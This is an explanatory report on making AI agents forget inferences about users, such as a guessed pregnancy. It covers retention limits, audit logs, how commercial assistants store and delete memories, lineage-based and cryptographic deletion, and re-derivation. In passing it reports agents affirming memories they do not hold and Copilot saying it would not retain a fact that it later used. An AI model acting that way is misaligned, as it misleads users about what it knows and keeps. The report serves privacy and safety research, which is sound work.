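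Deletion may also make an agent more likely to accept unsupported claims about its past conclusions. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests for what it calls memory-level sycophancy, where a model affirms a memory that is not in its store. A user might insist that the agent had concluded last month that a certain medicine was safe for him. If the operator has deleted the agent's conclusions from that month, the agent cannot check the claim and may simply agree.

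### Logs that the agent cannot read

Forgetting also makes an agent's actions harder to investigate. DeChant observes that explaining why an agent acted requires an accurate history of what it did, and he lists monitoring among the benefits of memory. Suppose the agent in the pregnancy example stops showing the woman vacancies that involve travel. Chen and colleagues' experiment with flights to Hawaii shows that such treatment is technically possible. If she complains in July, the most important evidence of discrimination is the inference "probably pregnant", which the operator deleted in April under the rule.

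One reply is to delete the inference from the agent's working memory on schedule but keep a copy in a sealed log that only auditors can open. This fits DeChant's principles, which call for memories that people can detach from the system. He also argues that an agent's own history is the easiest information to withhold from it, because the agent can't look it up on the internet.

A sealed log would stop the line from influencing the agent, but most of the risk of exposure would remain, because a court can order the operator to open the log and a thief can steal it. Keeping the log would also breach the rule as worded, which makes no exception for copies the agent cannot read.

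A possible compromise is to log what kind of inference contributed to an action, and when, but not its content. An investigator could use an entry such as "health inference used in job search, 9 April" to decide where to look, but not to establish what the agent had believed, which is sometimes the point in dispute. The alternative is to keep the full log for longer than the agent keeps the inference, with strict rules on access, and to accept that the inference still exists until the log is deleted.

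### Rival constraints

A retention limit competes with other ways of controlling what an agent does with its conclusions.

| Constraint | Does the inference stay in storage? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain inferences | No, if the ban works | Revealing entries outside the banned categories |
| Limit on use | Yes | Breach, subpoena or a change of policy |
| Access by task | Yes | The same, plus misuse within the permitted task |
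| Memory on the user's device | Yes, in her hands | The agent's own behaviour |
| Retention limit | Until the deadline | Everything that happens before the deadline |

*Bans* protect the user from the first day. Frazier and Joseph ask whether people should be able to declare whole categories off-limits, such as finance, health, intimate relationships or political views. For the most dangerous categories, a ban looks better than a 30-day limit because a lot can go wrong in 30 days. But the agent also loses the harmless uses, and a ban on health inferences may fail to block a plan such as "pasteurised cheese only".

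*Limits on use* address sycophancy more precisely than deletion does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a user's profile when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. Pulipaka and colleagues tried several written instructions on five models. An instruction to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced failures but also suppressed helpful uses. A more detailed instruction, to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's opinions as fact, balanced these effects better.

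*Access by task* goes further and keeps irrelevant memories out of the context window. Dorri and Zwick propose separate stores for areas such as health, finance and entertainment, with fresh consent before anything moves between them. Pulipaka and colleagues' tests show how hard it is to filter memories well. When they admitted only memories whose embeddings closely matched the question, average sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 per cent and intrusions from unrelated topics fell from 50 per cent to zero. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, so the filter had in effect switched memory off. Letting a second model choose the memories cut intrusions from 50 to 31 per cent with a modest loss of helpfulness, but barely affected sycophancy. A separate store for health would have the same limitation, because a memory can be relevant to a question and still lead the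 model to agree when it shouldn't.

*Memory on the user's device* changes who holds the inferences. If the operator keeps no copy, a breach of its systems would not expose them, and a subpoena would have to go to the user. But if the model runs on the operator's servers, the software must send the relevant memories there with every request. DeChant's warning about people who use an agent to spy on someone in their own household also applies, since a partner who can unlock the phone may be able to read "probably pregnant". Moving the memory also does not make the model's answers less sycophantic, because the model receives the same text wherever the file is stored.

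## Where deployed assistants keep what they infer

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot store their memories of a user on the operator's servers, not on the user's device. Claude Cowork, the version of Claude that carries out longer tasks, can't use its memory when it runs locally on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The operator would therefore have to do the forgetting, and how hard that is depends on the form in which its software stores inferences.

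### Four ways to store a memory

The simplest design keeps conversations word for word and searches them when an old one might help. Claude does this on paid plans, and the user can see each search as a step in the conversation. This design doesn't need to store a line reading "probably pregnant", because the transcript contains the woman's three questions and the model can draw that conclusion whenever a search returns them together.

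The inference is stored only if the assistant writes it into a reply, but it is then hard to remove by deleting the user's own messages. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a model that they live in Paris. The model's later replies reflect the location, so a reader can still work it out after the user has deleted the original message and the model's acknowledgement.

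Software such as mem0 stores each fact it extracts as a separate record. An inference such as "Probably pregnant, 28 March" is then a single entry with a date and an embedding. This form suits a retention limit best, because the software can attach a deadline to the entry and delete it without changing other entries. It is less suited to separating stated facts from inferences, unless the software also stores where each statement came from.

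MemGPT, a research system modelled on a computer's operating system, moves text between the context window and an external store. As Ohrimenko describes it, the model also maintains a recursive summary of earlier conversation. If $S_n$ is the current summary and $x_n$ the messages about to leave the context window, the model writes

$$S_{n+1} = f(S_n, x_n),$$

so anything in an early summary can pass into every later one. An inference is now half a sentence in a paragraph, perhaps "planning a quiet summer, probably pregnant, prefers short flights". To delete it, the operator has to have the paragraph rewritten. The messages from March are no longer part of the calculation by then, so the software can't easily tell which words came from them. A deadline on the summary as a whole doesn't work well either. If each rewrite counts as a new record, the summary never gets old enough to expire, and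 if it doesn't, the agent loses everything at once.

A-MEM, another research system, stores linked notes. The model gives each note keywords, tags and a short description, and links it to related notes. It may also rewrite the descriptions of older notes when a new one arrives. For example, it might first tag the question about folic acid "supplements", then, after the question about maternity leave, change the folic acid note's description to "one of several questions about expecting a child". The inference is then stored in labels attached to a raw record that the forgetting rule allows the operator to keep. To remove it, the operator would have to delete the description, the tags, perhaps the links, and any embedding computed from them, but leave the question.

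### What the assistants keep

Commercial assistants mix these designs. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote separate entries during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". A year later OpenAI added what it calls dreaming, a background process that reads many past conversations and records what seems useful. The version that began to reach users in June 2026 continually updates a broad summary, although some users can switch back to the list of separate entries.

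Users can read and correct this summary, but it does not contain everything ChatGPT can draw on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The list of sources that may appear below a reply can also be incomplete. An inference that the user cannot find anywhere could therefore affect an answer.

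Even when a user can see an assistant using information about them, it may be unclear whether the assistant inferred it. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore and suggests restaurants that take reservations "because you dislike cramped solo seating". Nothing in the reply shows whether the user once said this or ChatGPT worked it out from earlier choices.

Claude's memory is easier to inspect. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude would write to memory during chats instead of summarising them afterwards. Claude stores short files by topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. By default, it does not store information about sensitive topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics. If users choose to include these topics, a notice appears whenever Claude saves something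 about them. Claude never saves certain other information, including criminal history and immigration status.

"Probably pregnant" should therefore stay out of Claude's memory by default, though "buys only pasteurised cheese" might be saved. If a user turns the sensitive setting on and later turns it off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved, so the software must be able to tell which entries are sensitive. Anthropic thus already has much of what it would need to enforce a retention limit on, for example, health inferences alone.

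Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the content that Gemini generates and Google collects. When memory is on, Gemini produces these insights from past chats and may use sensitive information the user provided there. Personal Intelligence lets eligible users connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history to Gemini. Google says this personalises Gemini with insights about the user's relationships and the "people in your world", which could well include a guess about the user's sister.

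Copilot also collects details from earlier chats automatically. Microsoft says these can include communication style, favourite topics, goals and recurring tasks. People do state their goals, but few describe their communication style to a chatbot, so Copilot will usually have to infer it.

| Assistant | Kept besides the chats | What the user can inspect | When the user deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
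| ChatGPT | Saved memories, or a summary that the software keeps updating | The saved list or a high-level summary | A saved memory can remain |
| Claude | Topic files | Every file | The files remain |
| Gemini | Saved instructions and insights from chats | A memory summary | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories and details from chat history | Saved memories | Saved memories remain |

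### What deletion removes, and when

A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the user's account immediately. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* promises permanent deletion within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already separated the chat from the account and removed identifying details, or must keep it for security or legal reasons, such as a court order. The same 30-day limit applies to deleting a whole account. Files saved to ChatGPT's library stay there until the user deletes them separately.

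In November 2026 a news report appeared to add another deadline. The headline of Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, cited OpenAI's help center for the claim that a memory summary can survive for 30 days after the user deletes the chat behind it. OpenAI makes no such statement. Besides the 30 days for deleted chats, it gives two other periods of the same length:

- After a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep logs of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.
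- After a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules what it remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. The chats themselves stay.

Neither 30-day period limits how long a memory can outlast a deleted chat. A saved memory can stay until the user deletes it, which is worse than the headline of Rojas's article suggests. For the newer summary, OpenAI says only that deletions and updates can take time to propagate. The body of the article quotes both periods correctly, so only the headline is wrong.

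To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete it from the saved memories and the summary, delete every chat that mentions it (including archived ones) and any relevant files, and disconnect any app that contains it. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. On some plans the saved memories also have a version history, which may still contain entries that ChatGPT has overwritten.

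Even after a user deletes the whole summary, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats if the user turns memory back on. This is *re-derivation*, in which a system reaches a deleted conclusion again from the data that remains. OpenAI describes it as normal behaviour.

Anthropic's redesign changed what happens to Claude's memory when a chat expires or the user deletes it. The older system, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, updates its summary of the user's chats every 24 hours and drops deleted conversations from it. The new system's topic files remain after the chat behind them is gone. (Anthropic also says that memory follows its retention rules for chats, which seems to conflict with this.) If a user deleted all three questions, the old system would remove the inference within a day, but the new one may keep it indefinitely. The old system's weakness was that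 if she deleted only the inference and kept the questions, a later update could bring it back.

Two of the companies do set long deadlines, but for deleting chats rather than inferences. Gemini deletes a user's activity after 18 months by default, and the user can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. Microsoft keeps the conversation history of its consumer Copilot for 18 months. Gemini's deadline may also limit some inferences indirectly, since Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop personalising replies with information from it. The deadline doesn't apply to chats that human reviewers have read, which Google disconnects from the user's account and keeps for up to three years.

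Assistants usually keep the memories themselves indefinitely. In the workplace version of Copilot, Microsoft keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, even if the chat they came from is gone. Turning the feature off stops Copilot from using the memories but doesn't delete them.

Ohrimenko tried deletion in three of the products. The user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and ChatGPT repeated it in the next exchange. In Copilot, the user removed a fact from the saved memories and Copilot said it would not retain it, but Copilot later referred to the fact, which was still in the chat history. In Gemini, the user deleted the individual messages that mentioned Paris, but the location remained available through Gemini's replies. These are single demonstrations, so they show that deletion can fail but not how often it does.

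### What ChatGPT had saved about real users

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT's memory had saved in practice. They recruited 80 regular users, who obtained their data under European data protection law and donated it to the study. Of these users, 65 had saved memories, totaling 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations. In those conversations, about one user message in eleven led ChatGPT to save something.

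In the study, ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the entries without being asked, 52 per cent of the entries contained psychological information about the user, and 84 per cent were grounded in what the user had written. All three figures depend heavily on how the researchers measured them.

The 96 per cent figure comes from a search of the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", which found one in only 84 cases. A request worded differently, or made in a language the search didn't cover, would be counted as ChatGPT's own initiative. The true figure may therefore be somewhat lower, but only a great many missed requests would change the conclusion.

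Most of the entries counted in the 52 per cent are less intrusive than that figure may sound. GPT-4o sorted the entries into seven kinds of mental state, and 73 per cent of the psychological ones recorded a desire, while only 14 per cent recorded an emotion. One of the more personal entries recorded a user's fear of failure, especially in big career decisions. The count also doesn't separate what people said about themselves from what ChatGPT concluded, so it doesn't measure how much ChatGPT inferred.

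The 84 per cent figure is the least reliable of the three as evidence that the memories were accurate. It is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared somewhere in the user's history, not a share of entries. The average was 47 per cent when the researchers compared entries only with the message that triggered them, 63 per cent with the conversation so far, and 84 per cent with the full history. A longer text contains more words to match, so some of that rise would occur even if ChatGPT were guessing.

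The full history also included memories that ChatGPT had saved earlier. If ChatGPT wrote "probably pregnant" in March and repeated it in April, the first entry would count as support for the second. GPT-4o used the same history when it rated about 23 per cent of entries as going beyond what the user had written, so the real share of inferences could be higher.

OpenAI has said that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to. Yet 7 per cent of the entries contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, most often health data, and about a third of the participants had health information in memory. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o also did this labelling and agreed with human annotators only 73 per cent of the time.

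The sample limits how far the results apply. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nearly all lived in Europe or the United States. Each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the sample leaves out occasional users, who probably have fewer memories. More importantly for late 2026, the study covered only entries that ChatGPT saved during a conversation, not the summaries it now writes in the background.

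### Memories that fade but stay

Some commercial systems already update memories as they age. ChatGPT can change the memory of a planned trip to the past tense once the date has passed, while keeping its content. In the pregnancy example, the same process might change "probably pregnant" to "probably has a baby" by the end of the year. ChatGPT would then have updated the entry by drawing a new inference from an old one.

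Salesforce, which sells software for customer-service agents, comes closer to treating inferences as a separate category. *Agentic Memory* describes three kinds of record about a customer: conversation summaries, facts and preferences. Each preference has a confidence score from 0 to 1. Preferences the customer stated explicitly score higher than those the system inferred, which can never score above 0.75. Preferences also lose relevance over time unless a later conversation reinforces them.

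Salesforce does not give a formula for the decay, but a common one illustrates how it might work. Suppose a preference starts with confidence $c$ and loses half its score every $h$ days, so that after $t$ days the score is

$$s(t) = c \cdot 2^{-t/h}.$$

If the agent ignores anything that scores below a threshold $\theta$, it stops using the preference after

$$t^* = h \log_2 \frac{c}{\theta}$$

days. With a half-life of 30 days and a threshold of 0.2, an inferred preference that starts at 0.75 drops out of use after 57 days, and a stated one that starts at 1 does so after 70. The cap on inferences therefore makes a difference of about 12 days. Under this formula the gap is always 0.42 half-lives, whatever the threshold, and each reinforcement postpones the date.

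On day 58 the agent no longer mentions the preference, but the record still exists. If an engineer lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, the agent will use the preference again for another month. Ranking an inference lower reduces its influence on the agent, which helps with sycophancy and stale assumptions, but it doesn't reduce the exposure of the stored record.

The decay also applies only to preferences. "Prefers short flights" would fade, but "expecting a baby in October" fits Salesforce's description of a fact, which includes relationships and key dates. Facts persist indefinitely, as do summaries of conversations unless someone deletes them. If the system stored its guess about the pregnancy as a fact, its most sensitive inference about her would not decay.

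## Deleting an inference together with everything written from it

In the simplest sense of forgetting, an agent forgets an inference when the operator deletes it and every memory the agent wrote from it. In the pregnancy example, those memories include the holiday line of 15 April, which ends "expecting a baby", and may include a profile entry. If the operator deletes only the March line on 27 April, the conclusion remains in the holiday line and in any such profile entry.

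To find those places, the software needs a record of *lineage*, which lists, for each derived memory, the items the model saw when it wrote it. Ameur and colleagues call these items the memory's parents. Raw records have no parents. An item's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. If $\mathrm{Anc}(o)$ stands for the ancestors of an item $o$, the *lineage closure* of a set of items $\Phi$ is

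$$\mathrm{Cl}(\Phi) = \Phi \cup \{o : \mathrm{Anc}(o) \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset\},$$

that is, the items themselves and everything that has at least one of them among its ancestors.

The closure includes only what was derived from the deleted item. For "probably pregnant" it contains the holiday line, the profile entry and the embeddings of all three, but not the woman's questions from March, because "probably pregnant" was inferred from them. This fits the forgetting rule, which lets the operator keep raw records. If she had deleted her question about folic acid instead, the closure would have been larger, because it would have included "probably pregnant" and everything derived from it.

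### Which memories count as descendants

Nobody can easily tell which parts of its context a model actually used. Ohrimenko therefore treats all of them as used. Under her rule a message *taints* every later reply whose context contained it, every reply whose context contained one of those replies, and so on down the chain. She writes the full set as

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in \mathrm{context}(m')} \mathrm{Dep}(m').$$

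In her Paris example, $\mathrm{Dep}(m_1)$ contains the user's statement, the model's acknowledgement and the two later replies that reveal the city. It would still contain all four if the statement had left the context window before the model wrote the last reply.

The rule is strict enough that if "probably pregnant" happened to be in the context when the agent noted that the woman's car insurance runs out in June, the insurance note is tainted and must be deleted. Ohrimenko accepts that some applications could relax the rule, for instance by deleting only replies that had the message directly in their context, or by estimating which items influenced a reply most.

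Ameur and colleagues prove that, under strictness, no memory outside the closure of a record $s$ can depend on $s$. They assume that a model's output depends only on its context, its weights and chance, and that the raw records are independent of one another. If a memory is outside the closure, its parents must be too, because any memory with a parent in the closure is itself in the closure. The result follows by induction from the earliest memory. The proof fails if the software lists only the parents that seem to matter, because a model can copy a detail from an item left off the list.

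Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM around her rule. It keeps all messages in a database, next to a graph with an arrow from each message to every reply whose context contained it. For each new question, DeLLM retrieves the most similar messages, five at most, and gives the model only those, in a fresh session. When the user asks it to delete something, it finds the matching messages, follows the arrows forward and deletes everything it reaches.

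Unlike an ordinary chatbot, DeLLM does not automatically show the model the latest exchange. If it did, each reply would influence the next, so deleting one message would mean deleting the rest of the conversation.

In her main test of deletion, 100 invented people each told the system ten facts about themselves and then asked it to remove one. An ordinary agent that kept the whole conversation in context and was instructed to honour such requests still answered 96 to 98.5 per cent of questions about the removed facts correctly, depending on which of two small OpenAI models it ran on. DeLLM answered 2.5 per cent correctly, close to the 1 to 1.7 per cent that a model with no memory got by guessing. DeLLM still answered every question about the facts people wanted to keep.

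Searching for similar text and deleting the matches worked much worse. In a test on 20 of these people, a search broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate deleted so much other text that the agent could answer only 25.8 per cent of the questions about the remaining facts.

DeLLM loses some accuracy by reading so little. In two comparisons on questions about long conversations between people, it scored 79 and 69 per cent, while a model with the full text scored 84 and 76. The deletion test was also easier because each request identified the message to remove. A vague request such as "forget where I live" is harder to match to messages. A retention limit avoids this difficulty, since the deadline belongs to a particular record. The graph also has no arrows between the user's own messages, so deleting "I live in Paris" would leave in place a message saying that she usually runs beside the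 Seine.

### Deleting only the original

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much of an item remains when the operator deletes it but keeps what was written from it. They planted random codes, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in chat histories. The software stored the histories as raw messages and, in some versions, also as lists of key facts or one-sentence summaries. The researchers then deleted each code in several ways and tried to get the agent to reveal it.

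| What the software did | Codes recovered from key-fact memory, Gemma 3 12B | Codes recovered from key-fact memory, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Deleted the code from the raw text only | 21% | 22% |
| Also rewrote, dropped or redacted the derived copy | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the raw text made no measurable difference to what the agent could reveal from the derived memory. Recovery was about 20 per cent both before and after the deletion, because the model had seldom copied the code into its notes. Every method that reached the derived copy brought recovery to zero.

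The deletion test used 50 chat histories, while other parts of the study used 500, and its secrets were artificial random codes, which summaries tend to lose. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that compression removed exact strings but left facts that a model could paraphrase mostly intact. An inference such as "probably pregnant" is easy to paraphrase, so the share that survives in derived memory could be well above 20 per cent, and a search for the exact string would miss the paraphrases.

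Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, found a much higher rate with a "summary" that joined all the records together word for word and so lost no information. They gave an agent a secret, let the software build the summary, deleted the original record and then asked for the secret directly. The agents gave the right answer in 68 per cent of 200 cases, while twins that went through the same steps without receiving the secret never did. When the software also removed every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt it from the remaining records, recovery fell to zero. Saleh and colleagues describe that zero as an idealised upper bound, because their software had a complete record of each summary's sources.

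Memory software in use generally has no such record. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of persistent memory, finds that forgetting mechanisms typically edit one form of a record and leave its derived copies in place. It counts removing those copies among the least-implemented parts of the field. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems, including mem0 and A-MEM, on records of agents using tools and carrying out long tasks. After a deletion, between 69.8 and 89.6 per cent of the affected items remained available to the agent.

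Their system first withdraws the whole closure (the inference and everything written from it) from use, and only then tries to rebuild parts of it. When the lineage is complete, the system leaves nothing exposed, which follows from its design. Removing some of the lineage links at random gave a more informative result.

| Share of links missing | Affected items still available |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
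| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

If one link is missing from the record, deletion can miss every memory beyond it. An operator that started recording lineage today would also have none for the memories its agents had already written.

### Asking an agent to forget

Users mostly ask for deletion in ordinary language, so the agent has to recognise the request and act on it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called Bemula, in which 50 invented users' conversations with an assistant include 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation has a control version with small talk in place of the requests, so that a system earns no credit for "forgetting" what it never stored.

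To pass a request, a system had to stop revealing the target, withstand five kinds of trick question about it, and still know three unrelated facts about the user. For most requests it also had to be able to learn a new fact of the same kind. The best system passed 2 of the 135, or 1.5 per cent, and most passed none. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model:

| System | What a request can do to stored memory | Correct on questions about the target | Unrelated facts kept | Requests passed |
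|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript in context | Nothing, the model can only obey the instruction | 53.6% | 46.0% | 1 |
| LangMem | Remove notes that the software happens to retrieve | 40.6% | 74.0% | 2 |
| A-MEM | Overwrite related notes, but not delete them | 29.5% | 54.0% | 0 |
| mem0 | Remove a fact, if the update step decides to | 17.0% | 86.7% | 0 |
| LightMem | Nothing during the conversation | 12.9% | 94.0% | 0 |

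In most of these systems, the request to forget never reached the store as an instruction. The simplest system tested only stores and searches messages, so it saved "please forget this" as another message. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of dialogue into notes once and never edits them, so a request could affect only the notes on the stretch that contained it.

Systems that did react often removed or withheld too much. With a different model, LangMem lost facts that nobody had asked it to remove, including a user's street address. The system with the whole transcript in context also tended to answer "I don't have that information" to questions about unrelated facts.

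These results are less relevant to a retention limit than they seem. Xie and colleagues deliberately never called any system's delete function, because they wanted to know whether an agent would act on a request by itself. A timer that enforces a deadline would call the function directly, so the model wouldn't need to understand anything. The low pass rate is mainly an argument against relying on users' requests. It is also low partly because one wrong answer out of many fails the whole request.

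Bemula is one of the few tests that directly cover requests to forget an inferred fact, and it includes 13 of them. In one, the user has mentioned an address and a moving date but never how long they have lived there, and tells the agent to delete "that inferred detail". The benchmark accepts either deleting the two facts or keeping them and no longer drawing the conclusion. The control version checks that the agent could draw the conclusion in the first place.

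No system earned credit for resisting more than 53.1 per cent of the trick questions on any type of request, including those about inferred facts. Only 13 requests concerned inferred facts, so Xie and colleagues treat comparisons between types as descriptive. The test measures whether the agent will still state the inference, not whether the system ever wrote it down, so a system could pass without deleting any record.

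### Making every descendant unreadable at once

All the methods so far have to find and delete each descendant. Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, avoids this search by encrypting each item with its own key and arranging the keys so that losing an item's key makes all its descendants unreadable.

1. The software holds one secret, $S$. Each item $o$ has a random tag $t_o$, and from $S$ and the tag the software can compute an unpredictable value $F(S, t_o)$.
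2. For a raw record, that value is the key: $k_o = F(S, t_o)$.
3. For a derived memory $d$ with parents $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the software mixes the parents' keys with the memory's own value:

$$k_d = \mathrm{HKDF}\big(k_{p_1} \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, k_{p_m} \,\|\, F(S, t_d);\ I_d\big).$$

4. To delete an item, the software replaces $S$ with a new secret that still gives the right value for every tag except that item's.

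HKDF is a standard function that turns secret inputs into a new key. The bars join the inputs end to end, and $I_d$ is a label that contains the tag. Nobody can compute $k_d$ without all of the inputs.

Step 4 is called *puncturing*, and it uses a tree of numbers. $S$ starts as a single random number at the top. A one-way function computes two more numbers below each number, and after 32 levels every possible tag has its own number at the bottom. To puncture a tag, the software deletes the numbers on the path from the top to that tag and keeps the ones that branch off the path, at most 32 of them. It can still compute every other number at the bottom from these, but it can't recover the deleted one because the function works only downwards.

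If the operator punctures the tag of "probably pregnant" on 27 April, the software can no longer compute that line's key. The key of the holiday line needed it as an input, so that key is lost too, and so is the key of the profile entry. Every encrypted copy of these three entries becomes unreadable, including those in old backups. The woman's three questions keep their keys, because a record's key doesn't depend on anything inferred from it. The operator can delete an inference without touching the records behind it because each derived memory also contributes a value of its own in step 3.

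Embeddings need separate treatment, since an agent has to search many of them at once. In the tests with real conversations, Linera stored them in groups of up to 64, each under a key that combined all its members' keys. After a deletion, it rebuilt the affected groups without the deleted items.

Ameur and colleagues tested the system on ten long two-person conversations, with 5,953 messages in total. They planted 71 secrets, such as the code for a new apartment door, and had Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, write facts and summaries of each session. They then deleted the messages that contained the secrets and simulated an attacker who had every file and the current keys.

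| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item, with no lineage | 67 |
| Linera, with the three most similar items in context as parents | 13 |
| Linera, with everything in context as parents | 0 |

"Recovered" includes cases where a readable memory revealed only the topic of the secret, as in all 13 cases in the third row. But for 60 of the 71, the model had copied the exact secret into a derived memory. Giving each item its own key therefore helped little, because the model's copy stayed readable after the original message became unreadable.

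The theory predicts the zero in the last row. Ameur and colleagues prove that if the standard encryption they build on is secure, an attacker with the files and the current keys learns nothing about the contents of the closure, regardless of which model wrote the memories.

They also state the limits of the proof. The software that records lineage must capture everything that enters the model's context, and a tool that reads memory by another route would bypass it. Zhao and colleagues' figures on missing links suggest how much such a gap could matter. The lineage graph is unencrypted, so a thief could see that an item with, say, twelve descendants once existed, and when. The guarantee doesn't extend to model weights, to the computer's working memory at the moment of deletion, or to anything that had already left the system, such as an email the agent sent. It also doesn't cover information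 that other records carry. *MemCut* (2026) found that models can often still work out a fact from such records after a cleanup.

The experiments used open models of at most 7 billion parameters. A stronger model may copy secrets more often or less often, which would change the figures for ordinary deletion but not the guarantee.

Another difficulty is that the test conversations included no turns from the agent whose memory Linera was managing. A real agent's replies are also derived, so "since you're expecting, avoid the brie" belongs to the closure of the March line, as it would under Ohrimenko's rule. If an operator stored the agent's replies as raw records, without parents, that sentence would remain readable after the deletion.

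### The price of a complete closure

Treating everything in the context as a parent means deleting many memories that had nothing to do with the deleted item. Ameur and colleagues found that the loss follows a simple formula. Suppose a derived memory has $f$ turns of conversation among its ancestors, and users delete each turn independently with probability $p$. The memory survives only if all $f$ turns do, which happens with probability

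$$(1-p)^f.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $f = 4$, this is $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$, so about 4 per cent of such memories disappear. With $f = 130$, it is $0.99^{130} \approx 0.271$, so about 73 per cent disappear.

| Turns deleted | Memories that survive, $f = 4$ | Memories that survive, $f = 130$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.1% | 27.1% |
| 5% | 81.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65.6% | About one in a million |

Both cases are realistic. Deleting 1 per cent of turns erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but 3.8 per cent when it extracted facts from four turns at a time and never read earlier memories.

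(The average $f$ for the session summaries was in fact 181.5, for which the formula gives a loss of 84 per cent. The real loss was smaller because $f$ varies a lot: memories from early in a conversation have few ancestors and tend to survive. Averaging the formula over the actual values predicts 77.2 per cent.)

In existing software, deleting one inference tends to remove many other memories. mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, so deletions spread quickly from one memory to the next. In a trial with 60 user messages, carrying out the deletion requests with Linera left 3 of 130 memories.

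Small windows didn't visibly worsen the agent's answers in these experiments. Ameur and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. With nothing deleted, the agent scored 31.8 using facts from four-turn windows and 27.8 using session summaries. After 1 per cent of turns were deleted, the scores were 30.7 and 13.8. But a four-turn window can't capture a pattern that takes weeks to emerge, and the test questions were mainly about things the speakers had said.

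The forgetting rule would delete more than a deletion rate of 1 per cent suggests, because every inference eventually reaches its deadline. Any memory derived from it must then be deleted too, even if that memory only restates what the user said. In software that feeds old summaries into new ones, this would soon apply to nearly every memory. If the model never reads earlier memories when it writes new ones, almost nothing is derived from an inference except its embedding and the replies in which the agent used it, so the operator can delete the inference and lose little else. An operator that expects to enforce a retention limit therefore has good reason to choose small windows from the start.

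As another remedy, Ameur and colleagues have the model rewrite the lost memories from what remains. After 1 per cent of turns were deleted, rewriting the 169 affected sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics processor, and the score for session summaries recovered from 13.8 to 27.9. Ohrimenko suggests doing the same for summaries in DeLLM.

Rewriting the summary works when a user has deleted a message, because the model no longer sees that message. It is much riskier when the operator has deleted an inference but kept the messages it was based on. To replace the summary of March, the model would read the woman's three questions again, and it might well write "probably pregnant" a second time, with a new date.

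## Whether a deleted inference can be worked out again

Deleting "probably pregnant" and everything the agent wrote based on it removes the record, but the agent can still reach the same conclusion from the woman's three questions. The most obvious objection to the forgetting rule is therefore that deleting an inference is pointless, because a capable model can draw it again on demand.

Data deleted from an ordinary database can also be worked out again. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that deletes an employee's salary band but keeps the person's team, job title and manager. Pay in that company depends on team and title, so anyone who can see the other columns can work out the salary band, even if the stored bytes have been perfectly erased.

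### The objection, premise by premise

The objection assumes that the evidence survives, that a model can combine it, and that something prompts the model to do so.

The evidence for a deleted inference usually survives, since the forgetting rule lets the operator keep raw records. But the agent may have drawn the inference from a web page that the software never saved, or the user may have deleted the chats behind it. The stored inference is then the only trace, and once it is deleted, the agent has no record from which to work it out again.

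It is hard to dispute that models can combine scattered evidence. *MemCut*, a benchmark for forgetting in agent memory, includes a check in which a model received all the indirect evidence for a secret but nothing that stated it. The model worked out 96 to 99 per cent of the secrets, although it could not get any of them from the best single message. The researchers had designed that evidence to be sufficient, and real histories are messier. Zaman and Garimella's model, for instance, was much better at guessing people's country than their age. Still, the case that models can combine such evidence will only get stronger as they improve.

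The last premise is the weak one. A model doesn't use old chats until software puts them in its context window, and a search for holiday ideas is unlikely to return a question about folic acid. But the agent's search for holiday ideas in April did return the stored line, although nobody had asked about pregnancy. Once that line is deleted, someone has to query the right records to recover the conclusion, and the operator can log or refuse that query.

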